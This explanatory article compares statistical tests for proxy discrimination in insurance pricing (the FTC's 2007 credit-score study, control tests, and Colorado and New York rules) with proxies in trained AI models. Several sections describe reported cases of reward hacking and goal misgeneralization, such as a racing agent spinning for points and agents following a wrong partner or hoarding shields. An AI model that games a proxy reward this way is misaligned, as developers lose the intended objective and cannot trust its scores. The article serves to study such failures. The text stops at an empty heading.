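# Testing whether an AI model pursues a proxy: what insurance regulation's tests can and cannot show

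## Proxies in insurance prices and in trained models

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, usually because nobody has measured the other or is allowed to use it. Insurance regulators encounter proxies when a price formula leaves out race, as many laws require, but still produces higher prices in neighbourhoods where many minority residents live. AI developers encounter them when a model that performed well in training turns out to pursue something that was only correlated with what they wanted. Regulators, academics and actuaries (the professionals who calculate insurance prices) have developed statistical tests for the insurance problem. The usefulness of those tests for an AI model depends on how similar the two problems are, and they are only partly similar.

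### How an insurer sets a price

A shop knows what a can of soup cost before selling it. An insurer sells a promise to pay for events that may or may not happen, so it has to estimate the cost. The ratemaking textbook of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, starts from one equation:

premium = losses + claim-handling expenses + other expenses + profit

Losses are what the insurer pays to claimants. Suppose that 2,000,000 insured units (a unit might be one house insured for one year) produce 100,000 claims averaging $3,000. The expected loss per unit is then 5% of $3,000, or $150. The price must also cover expenses and profit. In another of the textbook's examples, losses and claim handling come to $300 per unit and fixed costs to $25, while 25% of each premium goes to costs such as commission and 10% to profit. The remaining 65% must cover the $325, so the average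 price has to be $325 / 0.65 = $500.

Insurers adjust the average price using rating variables, the facts about a customer that set the price. The textbook's invented home insurer has a base rate of $500 for a standard risk and multiplies it by a factor for each variable. It groups zip codes into five territories, with factors from 0.80 to 1.15, so an otherwise standard house costs $400 to insure in the cheapest territory and $575 in the most expensive. Insurers also use underwriting guidelines to decide whether to accept a customer and in which tier, and they often use credit scores at this stage. The invented company's riskiest tier has a factor of 1.45, well above that of any territory. Real companies try to keep their guidelines confidential.

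A variable qualifies for use in pricing by correlating with cost. The US professional standard, quoted in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Approaches to Identify and/or Mitigate Bias in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2023), does not require an actuary to establish cause and effect. A proxy can therefore qualify, because its correlation with claims can come from its correlation with an attribute that the insurer is not allowed to use.

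### Forbidden attributes, and how they get back in

US state laws say that rates may not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Here, "unfairly discriminatory" refers only to price differences that don't match differences in expected cost. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022) points out that, under this standard alone, an insurer could argue for pricing on race if it could show a relationship with cost. Other state provisions ban the use of race, but they vary. Some states restrict its use in renewing or cancelling a policy but not in setting rates.

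A ban of this kind applies even when the banned variable is predictive, for social reasons. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) gives several. One is that people do not choose their race, as they would a fast car. They do not choose their age either, but pricing on age may be tolerable because everyone benefits from it at some age. Pricing on race can also prolong the disadvantage of a group that past discrimination harmed. Other bans protect behaviour that society wants. For example, US laws stop insurers from discriminating on the basis of intimate partner violence, since victims might otherwise avoid doctors and the police.

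When an insurer drops a forbidden attribute from its formula, the other variables still carry traces of it. The classic case is redlining, the refusal to serve districts with many minority residents. Chibanda describes the 1934 manual of the US Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages. Race was not one of its rating categories, yet the manual told underwriters to guard against "inharmonious racial groups". Modern insurers compute a territory factor from past claims, without any such instruction, but the price still correlates with race because people of different races live in different places. Regulators, industry and consumer groups disagree on whether an unintended correlation counts as proxy discrimination.

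British car insurance shows that much of an apparent ethnicity effect can disappear after adjustment for other factors. Citizens Advice, the charity that published *Popping the Bonnet*, had reported an "ethnicity penalty" of £250, and later of £307, without data on claims. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, then examined the question. British insurers had told the regulator that they neither collect ethnicity nor price on it, so the researchers matched 6.1 million policies by postcode to census areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Average premiums rose with the minority share of an area. In Luton, where that share is 43%, the unadjusted gap was almost £300 on an average premium of £627. It fell to £28 after the researchers accounted for expected claims costs, the driver's age, urban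 or rural location and policy details. In Ipswich, where the share is 6%, the adjusted gap was £4.

Most of the raw gap is therefore associated with differences in expected claims. Part of the reason may be that minority residents more often live in cities, which tend to have more crime. But the expected claims costs came from the insurers' own models. If those models overstated the risk in minority areas, adjusting for their estimates would hide the overstatement. Barakov and colleagues compared expected with actual claims and found that the two broadly tracked each other across areas. They could not run the full analysis on actual claims because 53% of those entries were missing or zero. The £28 is the gap that remains after adjusting for the insurers' own risk estimates, so it may not be the whole proxy effect. Reynolds, writing for the regulator in *Motor insurance pricing and local area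 ethnicity*, says of the cause of this gap that "we don't – and probably can't – know". Evidence from Illinois points to a larger remaining gap. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, estimate that drivers in minority zip codes there pay $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes of comparable risk.

Postcode is the easy case because anyone can identify it and debate its use. Frees and Huang distinguish it from a proxy that an algorithm builds from many variables. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes how a machine-learning model can in effect reconstruct the forbidden attribute from neutral features. Deleting any one of those features may then change little.

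### How a trained model comes to pursue a proxy

In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward, a number that scores what an AI model does, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model over many trials to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can seldom directly score the intended objective, which is what the developers want the model to achieve. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true value of an output y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the measurable stand-in used in training. For chatbots, the stand-in is often a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If people tended to prefer answers with an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, r̃ rises with those features even where r\* does not.

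Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions an agent in a racing game that spun in circles to collect points and never completed the race. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that people pick a reward that suits the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, average vehicle speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. The three researchers call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under some ordinary "base" behaviour. By their definition, reward hacking has occurred if optimizing that proxy leaves the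 true reward lower than it was under the base behaviour.

A model can also go wrong when its training reward is correct. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully around obstacles while accumulating negative reward. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability because goal misgeneralization requires competent behaviour. "Goal" here means only that the agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of that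 goal, not that the agent has an inner desire.

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the concepts closely related to reward hacking. In both, something correlated with the intended objective takes its place, but the two need different fixes. A better reward would help with the racing agent. The agent among the spheres already had the right reward, but its training lacked situations in which following the bot did not lead it to visit the spheres correctly.

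### The same roles, with different things missing

| | Insurance price | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The premium for a customer | An action, an answer or a score |
| Legitimate basis | Expected claims and expenses | The intended objective, such as the quality of an answer |
| Forbidden attribute | Race, or another attribute that the law names | Whatever should not drive the output, such as the length of an answer |
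| Suspect variable | Postcode or credit score | A feature of the input, or a component inside the model, that may carry the forbidden attribute; often unidentified |
| Who holds the data | The insurer has prices and claims but usually not race; the census has race by area | The developer has the model and its training data; nobody has a full record of the intended objective |

In insurance, the law has already named the forbidden attribute, but insurers lack a record of it. Legal caution is one reason. Frees and Huang give another, which is that an insurer holding such data must make sure it does not affect prices, and the simplest precaution is never to collect it. The American Academy of Actuaries lists three ways to fill the gap: asking customers, taking the data from third parties, or estimating it statistically. The possible proxies are mostly visible in the rating manual, except for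 those in the confidential underwriting rules. The legitimate basis for prices can eventually be measured in money as claims come in, though the measurement is noisy.

AI developers lack different information than insurers do. No statute lists the features that a model must not follow, and developers often learn of a proxy only after it causes bad behavior. Once somebody suspects a feature, it may be easy to measure, as when a computer counts the words in an answer. The intended objective is harder to measure, because nobody can tabulate true helpfulness the way an insurer tabulates claims. This makes insurance tests hard to borrow, since they typically compare customers of equal risk, and the AI equivalent would have to compare answers of equal quality.

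In AI, the forbidden attribute and the suspect variable also tend to be the same thing. When an insurer has removed race from its inputs, race can affect prices only through other variables. But a model can respond directly to the length of an answer, because the length is present in the text.

### Three questions about a suspected proxy

The question of whether a price or a model "uses a proxy" can mean any of three things, and the answer for the same system can depend on which is meant.

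In Luton, the output plainly correlates with the forbidden attribute, but correlation alone is weak grounds for complaint. Chibanda recounts an actuarial example in which minority drivers are younger on average and young drivers pay more. Average premiums therefore differ by race, even if age predicts accidents equally well within every racial group.

An output can depend on a forbidden attribute in a narrow or a wider sense. It depends in the narrow sense if changing the attribute alone would change the output. The audit in *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) found this dependence in some Italian car insurance quotes, where a driver's birthplace directly influenced the premium. An insurer with no ethnicity field passes the narrow test, since two drivers with identical records at the same address get the same quote. Its prices may still depend on race in the wider sense, because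 part of the weight on postcode may come from differences in claims that actually track race. That part would shrink if race were added to the pricing model. The control test checks for this by refitting the regression with race included.

Another question is whether the model would keep following the proxy if it no longer matched the intended objective. Insurers have less reason to ask this, because next year's customers live in much the same places as last year's and new claims allow a correction. For an AI model it may be the most important question, and the answers about correlation and dependence do not settle it. The agent among the spheres depended on its partner throughout training, as the designers intended when they included an expert to encourage learning from others. This dependence did no harm until the partner was wrong.

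Shah and colleagues saw the same thing in a simple grid game, where agents earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught them, and could pick up shields. Monsters were nearly always present in training episodes of 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields would have scored well, as would one that preferred them only under threat. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, and those trained on the short episodes kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200. The short-trained agents did not ignore apples entirely, so the degree to which a model keeps following a proxy after it stops being useful can vary.

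## The US study of credit scores in car insurance, 2007

A credit-based insurance score is a number that summarizes a person's borrowing history, such as late payments, bankruptcies, balances close to the credit limit and recent loan applications. Insurers use it to predict how much a customer will claim, not whether the customer will pay the premium. By 2007 all the major US car insurers used such scores, although nobody had established why they predict claims. Critics suspected that race was part of the reason. In the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, to study how scores relate to losses in an analysis that "controls for prohibited factors", including race. The FTC took this as an instruction to find out whether scores act as a proxy for these factors.

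### How the researchers added race to the data

The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) draws on records from five insurers that together held 27% of the US car insurance market in 2000. The records cover policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 and include the claims on each policy and the score of the first person named on it. The insurers had no data on race, so the researchers used data from the Social Security Administration, which asks about race when people apply for a Social Security card.

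Before 1981 the application form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", and more than half of the people with usable answers had filled in only that version. For those who had chosen "White" or "Other", the researchers used surname, sex, region of birth and the racial makeup of the census block to estimate the probability that they belonged to each racial or ethnic group. They based the estimates on people who had answered both versions. Someone with an 85% chance of being white, 10% of being Asian and 5% of being Hispanic was counted as three partial records with those weights.

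The income data were cruder because the FTC had only the median income of each customer's neighbourhood. The main analysis covered about 275,000 policies. About 90% of the customers were non-Hispanic white, compared with 81% of car owners nationally, so the researchers gave minority customers extra weight.

Credit scores differed greatly between racial and ethnic groups. The lowest tenth of scores included 26% of African Americans and 19% of Hispanics, while the highest tenth included only 3% and 5%. If all groups had the same distribution of scores, each of these figures would be 10%. Adjusting for neighbourhood income, age and sex barely narrowed the gap. However, a correlation with race does not by itself make the score a proxy for race.

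### Omitted-variable bias and the control test

An insurer's pricing model is usually some form of regression, a formula that statisticians fit to past data. Each variable has a coefficient, which is the change in predicted cost when that variable rises by one and the others stay the same. If the formula leaves out a variable that affects cost, the coefficients of the variables correlated with it include part of its effect.

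Suppose that half of an insurer's customers have a forbidden attribute (A = 1) and half do not (A = 0). A permitted variable W equals 1 for 80% of the customers with A = 1 and for 20% of the rest. The true cost of a customer is:

cost = 100 + 40A + 10W

The insurer may not use A, so it regresses cost on W alone. Customers with W = 1 cost 142 on average, because 80% of them have A = 1 (100 + 32 + 10). Customers with W = 0 cost 108 (100 + 8). The coefficient on W is therefore 34, although W itself adds only 10 to anyone's cost. The other 24 comes from A:

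34 = 10 + 40 × (0.80 − 0.20)

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. W stands in for A only if A predicts cost (the 40 in the last term) and is more common at one value of W than at the other (the 0.80 against 0.20 in the same term).

The control test adds A to the regression. The coefficient on W then drops from 34 to 10, a coefficient shift of 24. If W had no effect of its own, so that cost = 100 + 40A, adding A would reduce the coefficient from 24 to 0, which is also a shift of 24. The remaining coefficient, 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, distinguishes a useful variable with some borrowed weight from one with only borrowed weight, but the size of the shift alone does not.

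Birny Birnbaum, a former insurance regulator who works for the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, calls a variable with no effect of its own a perfect proxy. "All it was doing was predicting race, not the outcome," Birnbaum told a seminar of actuaries, according to the trade publication Carrier Management. A perfect proxy in this sense can't be identical to race, because if W equalled A for every customer, no regression could divide the effect between them. Birnbaum recommends that insurers include race when they estimate a model and leave it out when they set prices. If a variable does have some effect of its own, this method estimates it more accurately (10 in the example, not 34). Colorado's insurance regulator has since taken up the control test as well.

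A simpler check is whether W still predicts cost among customers with the same value of A. In the original example, customers with A = 1 cost 150 if W = 1 and 140 if W = 0. If W had no effect of its own, they would all cost 140. This test can refute the claim that a variable is only a proxy. It is little help in detecting a partial proxy, because a variable with a true effect of 1 and a borrowed effect of 24 would also pass, given enough data.

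### What the two tests found

Credit scores passed the within-group test. In each racial and ethnic group, people with lower scores generally had higher claims for all four types of coverage that the FTC examined. The pattern was uneven for minorities because the sample contained few of them. One African American customer with a very large claim and a heavy statistical weight distorted the estimate for a tenth of the scores. But the overall trend held in every case, and the FTC concluded that scores do not act solely as a proxy for race.

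Credit scores could still be a partial proxy if claims differed between groups in a way that scores could pick up. The table shows how African Americans' claims compared with those of non-Hispanic whites when the model included ordinary risk factors but no scores. It then gives the result of the control test, which is the ratio of claims in the lowest tenth of scores to claims in the highest tenth, before and after the researchers added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model.

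| Coverage | African Americans' claims relative to whites' | Lowest against highest scores, without race and income | The same, with race and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.01 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Injury to other people | 1.48 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage to own car | 1.43 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft, vandalism, fire and hail | 1.63 | 1.95 | 1.74 |

There was no proxy effect for property damage, where African Americans' claims were about the same as whites'. Asians had higher claims, but their scores were close to average. Omitted-variable bias requires a group to differ in both scores and claims, and neither group did. On the other three coverages, the effect of the score shrank, but most of it remained.

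The largest drop was for theft and the other risks in the last row, and the FTC advised caution about that result. The researchers had measured the riskiness of each area by its property damage claims, which come from accidents and are a poor guide to where thieves steal cars. African Americans and Hispanics are more often victims of car theft, so race may itself have been a proxy for neighbourhood in that regression.

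To express the proxy effect as one figure per group, the FTC first compared each customer's predicted claims with and without scores. Scores raised the average prediction by 10.0% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians. It then repeated the calculation with the score coefficients from the model that included race, ethnicity and income, but left those three factors out of the prediction itself. The increases fell to 8.9% for African Americans and 3.5% for Hispanics. The FTC attributed the differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, to scores serving as a proxy. They make up about a ninth of the total effect of scores for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics.

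Other rating variables had proportionally similar proxy effects. The FTC's measure of local risk raised Hispanics' predicted claims by 3.3% without the controls and 2.2% with them, so the controls removed a third of its effect on that group. Past claims and years with the same insurer also lost some of their effect, but the car's characteristics did not show the same pattern. A regulator that banned credit scores for having a proxy effect of this size would have trouble explaining why insurers could still use territory.

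### The search for a score with smaller gaps

Congress also wanted to know whether insurers could get comparable results from factors with less impact on minorities. The researchers started with 180 variables from each customer's credit history and built a baseline score from the 15 that best predicted claims. They then tried to remove the influence of race in two ways. First, they controlled for race, ethnicity and income while selecting the variables, and 13 of the 15 stayed the same. Then they built the score using only non-Hispanic white customers, so that differences between groups could not affect the selection. Eight variables changed, but the new ones were of the same types, such as missed payments and high debt.

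Both scores predicted claims about as well as the baseline, and the gaps between groups were nearly as large. This fits the small proxy effect. Controlling for race removes only the part of a variable's weight that comes from its correlation with race. If missed payments also predict claims among white customers, they stay in the score, and a group with more missed payments still scores lower.

The researchers then penalized variables directly for predicting race. They ranked each variable by how well it predicted claims, minus twice how well it predicted whether a customer belonged to a minority. Every variable that dealt directly with missed payments dropped out. The share of African Americans in the lowest tenth of scores fell from 27% to 14%, but the new score was a much weaker predictor of claims. Without the doubling, the penalty left much larger gaps between groups. The FTC concluded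 that no equally predictive score with smaller gaps was readily available, but acknowledged that someone might still build one.

### Two readings of the same result

The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 4–1 to issue the study. Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, accepted that the findings count against the idea that scores are mainly a proxy for race, but called them "no cause for celebration". June Holmes of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America said that there should now be "no doubt" about the value of credit information, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007).

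Consumer and civil rights groups urged Congress to reject the study and ban insurers from using credit scores. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007), they objected that the industry had "handpicked" the data, and said that even these data showed scoring was a proxy for race. Birnbaum was among the critics, so the dispute was not over the control test as a method.

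The two sides were partly using the word "proxy" for different things. The insurers did not count a variable as a proxy if it predicts claims within every group, while the consumer groups counted any variable that gets some of its weight from its correlation with race. The FTC's figures support both positions, since the part that comes from race is statistically significant but small. The FTC also found a strong connection between scores and losses, although it could not explain it, so its figures don't support the consumer groups' further claim that there was scant evidence of a meaningful connection.

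The complaint about the data is stronger. The five insurers volunteered records they had already assembled for an industry-sponsored study, and other companies in that study refused to share theirs. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, argued that the FTC should have used its legal power to make companies hand over data, and that the true proxy effect might be greater than the one it found. Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, replied that the insurers could not have skewed the records by race because they did not know their customers' race. The three commissioners also cited a separate industry database of claims, which showed the same relationship between scores and risk.

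That answers the suspicion of tampering well, but it doesn't show that the five companies were typical. For example, the sample probably contained too few of the riskiest drivers, because some of the insurers served them through subsidiaries whose records were not included. The FTC reran its risk models on the riskiest fifth of customers in the sample, and scores predicted claims about as well for them. The separate database and this rerun both support the link between scores and claims, but neither repeats the test for a proxy.

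Errors in the race data are a more specific reason to think the FTC's figure is too low. If 10% of the entries for A in the worked example were wrong at random, adding A would lower the coefficient on W from 34 to only about 21, so the test would detect little more than half of the true shift. The FTC's estimate of the proxy effect also shrank when it used only the racial makeup of each census block instead of its combined race data. Majoras and colleagues conceded that the race data were imprecise, but knew of nothing more precise.

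Poor measures of geography could have pushed the figure up. Snyder (2009), in *Supplemental Materials of American Insurance Association on Credit-Based Insurance Scoring*, pointed out that the FTC found no proxy effect for property damage, the coverage with the best control for local risk. With equally good controls elsewhere, Snyder argued, "all hints of a proxy effect would likely have disappeared". This is plausible for theft. It is less convincing for injury and collision, since the FTC reported that its measure of local risk was a powerful predictor for those coverages too, and a small proxy effect remained. Because one flaw lowers the estimate and another raises it, 1.1 points is a reasonable central figure, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it is too high or too low.

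In *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2017) had income data on individual policyholders, whereas the FTC had only neighbourhood medians. They found that scores do not proxy for income in a standard model of car insurance claims. Their result makes it less likely that the FTC missed a large income effect by measuring income badly, but it does not help answer the question about race.

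### The control test for an AI model

There appears to be no published study that applies the control test to an AI agent's objective, so this example works by analogy. Suppose that developers have a model that scores a chatbot's answers, and they suspect that it favours bulleted lists only because long answers tend to contain them. Length, the unintended factor, corresponds to race, and lists, the suspect feature, correspond to the credit score. The developers would take a sample of answers, regress their true quality on whether they contain a list, and then add length to the regression. If the coefficient on lists fell from 34 to 10, lists would still help predict quality, but less than they first seemed to. If it fell from 24 to 0, lists would be a perfect proxy in Birnbaum's sense.

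Data on true quality, the counterpart of the FTC's data on insurance claims, is hard to get. For mathematics and programming, developers can check the answer or run the code. For open-ended advice they would need ratings from people, and if the raters prefer long answers, the outcome is already biased and no control variable will remove that bias. The scoring model's own output can't serve as the outcome either, because a regression on it would describe what the model rewards rather than what it should reward.

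Length is easier to record than race was, so the developers can avoid the measurement error that probably shrank the FTC's estimate. But they first have to think of measuring length and lists. They also need records of whatever else affects quality, such as the difficulty of the question. Otherwise length may stand in for difficulty, much as race may have stood in for car theft in the FTC's regression.

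Even then, the regression shows only how many points a list should add to an answer's score. For an insurer that is nearly enough, because the regression is the pricing formula and correcting a coefficient corrects the price. A neural network has no single coefficient for lists, so the developers would have to estimate separately how much the model's score rises when an answer of the same length and content contains a list, and compare that with the 10 points a list should add.

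The sample must also have overlap, meaning it must include cases where one of the two things being distinguished occurs without the other, such as short answers with lists and long answers without them. In the worked example, a fifth of the customers in each half are such cases. Training data may contain no such cases. When the agent was trained among the coloured spheres, the expert bot never took a wrong order, so no regression on those episodes, however many there were, could have distinguished following the bot from visiting the spheres in the correct order.

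## Colorado and New York: turning a legal ban into a numerical test

The FTC estimated how much of a credit score's effect came from its correlation with race, but no law specified how large an effect would be too large. Colorado and New York have since tried to turn their bans on unfair discrimination into something an insurer can calculate. Before setting a limit, a regulator has to decide what the number should measure, and Americans disagree about what proxy discrimination is.

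### What counts as proxy discrimination

In 2021 the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers that writes model laws, adopted the narrowest definition of proxy discrimination. It covers only the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for race or another listed attribute, for the purpose of discriminating. An example is a manager telling staff to avoid a zip code because Black families live there. Insurers' associations have favoured definitions of this kind, arguing that prices should follow expected cost, so a variable that predicts cost is legitimate whatever else it correlates with. An insurer that doesn't know its customers' race also can't easily correct for a variable's correlation with race. But software now selects variables from thousands of candidates, and there may be no intention behind any particular choice.

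In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) drop the requirement of intent. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the company at least partly because it is linked to membership of that group. This can happen by accident whenever the forbidden attribute predicts something the company cares about. For example, if a life insurer may not use genetic tests, its model might still learn that people who visit a support website for carriers of a dangerous mutation tend to die younger. The visits are useful to the insurer because they reveal the mutation. Prince and Schwarcz argue that blocking the obvious proxies does little good, because a model can find others.

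The widest definition is disparate impact, which means an unjustified unequal effect. It comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, because the company had not shown that the requirements related to doing the job. A case of this type now has up to three steps:

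1. The person complaining shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with a smaller effect, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

Supporters of this approach point out that a harmful practice does the same damage to a group whether or not anyone meant it. Insurers reply that almost any accurate price will affect groups unequally if their average risks differ.

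The definitions can give opposite results, as they do for the invented insurer from the discussion of omitted-variable bias. Each customer's true cost was 100 + 40A + 10W. The insurer could not use the forbidden attribute A, so it charged 108 to customers with W = 0 and 142 to those with W = 1. On average, customers with A = 1 pay 135.20 and the others pay 114.80. The price is acceptable under NCOIL's definition because nobody intended this difference, but it is proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's because 24 of the extra 34 charged to customers with W = 1 comes from A.

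The verdict under disparate impact is less clear. The gap is 20.40, and the insurer can justify using W because it predicts cost. Charging only 10 for W, with prices of 120 and 130, would cut the gap to 6. But customers with W = 1 cost 142 on average, so the insurer would lose 12 on each of them and overcharge everyone else by the same amount. Whether this counts as an alternative depends on how much accuracy the law requires an insurer to give up.

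### Colorado's definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) defines unfair discrimination without requiring intent. It applies to "external consumer data", such as credit scores, shopping habits and court records, and to algorithms that use them. Using such data is unfair discrimination if they correlate with a protected attribute and their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". The underlying practice includes losses, so the statute allows unequal effects that match differences in cost.

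It is not obvious how to calculate the excess. In the example, customers with A = 1 cost 148 on average and the others cost 102. The insurer could say that the price gap of 20.40 is well below the cost gap of 46. A consumer group could answer that W itself adds only 10 to anyone's cost, so a charge of 34 is far too high. The statute's wording allows both arguments. The legislature left the method to the state's insurance commissioner, who must adopt rules by which insurers can show, "to the extent practicable", that they have tested their models.

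The statute does not require insurers to ask customers for their race. It also makes the information insurers submit confidential, though the commissioner may publish aggregated data, so outsiders might never see how a particular insurer's model performed.

### The 2023 draft test

In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance released *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which proposed a test for life insurers. Each year, an insurer that uses external data would use each applicant's name and address to estimate whether the applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white. It would then run two regressions.

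The first would model whether the insurer approved or denied each application. The second would model the premium per $1,000 of cover. Both would include the inferred race of the applicant, and the insurer could also control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. For each minority group, the insurer would then check:

- whether the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 5% of the time;
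- if so, whether the approval rate differs from that of white applicants by at least 5 percentage points, or the premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies.

An insurer below either limit could stop there. This favors small companies, because an insurer with few Black applicants may have too little data to find a significant gap of any size. The equivalence tests in the Illinois audit reverse the burden of proof. But the first stage is strict in another respect, because its list of controls leaves out health, so a gap that reflects different rates of illness could also trigger the second stage.

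The second stage is a control test that adds inferred race to all the insurer's variables. If the coefficient of any external variable changed, that variable and the model using it would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer would have to fix the problem. The draft sets no minimum size for the change at this stage. In real data, adding a variable almost always changes the other coefficients a little, so an insurer that reached the second stage would probably have to treat most of its external variables as discriminatory.

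A deeper problem is that the draft uses a different outcome variable in the regression. The FTC regressed claims on credit scores, whereas Colorado's insurers would regress their own decisions and prices. The invented insurer's customers with A = 1 pay 8% more than the average of 125, so with enough data the insurer would fail the first stage. In the second stage, it regresses its price on W and gets a coefficient of 34. Adding A leaves the coefficient at 34, because the price depends only on W. The coefficient shift is therefore zero, even though 24 of the 34 comes from W acting as a proxy for A.

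The borrowing happened earlier, when the insurer estimated costs without A, so a regression on the finished prices cannot detect it. The second stage could still detect human underwriters treating applicants of different races differently. Its result could also reflect a poor fit, for example if a simple regression is applied to prices from a complicated model. A test for borrowed weight would need data on deaths, the counterpart of the FTC's claims data. Deaths accumulate slowly in life insurance, which is a practical reason to test decisions instead, but the two tests measure different things.

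Life insurers objected to how closely the draft prescribed the method. The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that the industry's version allows more choice of outcomes, control variables and methods of inferring race. It also controls for the output of the insurer's model, so it detects only gaps that the output does not already contain. If the model sets the price and the price is the outcome, the test cannot find a gap. In the example, customers with the same model output pay the same price whatever their value of A, so the test does not show the gap of 20.40.

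### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services took a looser approach in its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which sets out its expectations for insurers that use outside data or AI in underwriting and pricing. The letter follows the steps of a disparate impact analysis. An insurer should assess whether its model has disproportionate adverse effects on a protected group or on similarly situated customers, meaning customers who are alike in the ways that legitimately matter. If it does, the insurer should look for a lawful and fair explanation. Even if there is one, the insurer should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs.

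In a court case, the plaintiff has to find the alternative. New York's letter gives that job to the insurer, which has the data and can refit the model. This makes the third step much more realistic, although the insurer also judges whether an alternative meets its needs.

As Xin and colleagues describe it, the letter encourages numerical assessments but does not prescribe a method. The department does not expect insurers to collect more data on race for this purpose, and allows them to rely on race "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies". New York therefore avoids the flaw in Colorado's second stage, but it has no common standard, so two insurers with the same prices could choose different methods and reach different conclusions.

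### The rules in late 2026

Colorado regulates how insurers manage their models but has not yet set rules for testing them. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* first took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their models, put the board or one of its committees in charge of oversight, and monitor how the models' performance changes. The statute covers religion, sex, disability and several other attributes, but the regulation's framework concerns race. Insurers must also correct any unfair discrimination they detect through the state's testing requirements, which do not yet exist.

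The regulation also requires insurers to describe their tests in an annual report. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) waived this description for life insurers' reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but required it in later ones. The state reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, five years after the statute, and had still not settled on a numerical test. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers, and applies to each type of insurance until the state adopts a testing rule for it.

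Other regulators have concentrated on how insurers supervise their AI systems. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, issued a model bulletin in December 2023 that calls for testing for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026, and that 12 states were piloting a standard tool for examining insurers' AI governance. The NAIC has since expanded the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. A Connecticut proposal, reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026), would go further by requiring continuing tests and mechanisms for halting unauthorized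 actions by AI systems.

Federal policy has moved away from disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to give enforcing it a low priority and asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it. Insurance is mainly a state matter in the US, so the order did not repeal Colorado's statute or New York's letter, but it gave insurers a possible argument against them.

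### How to infer race from a name and an address

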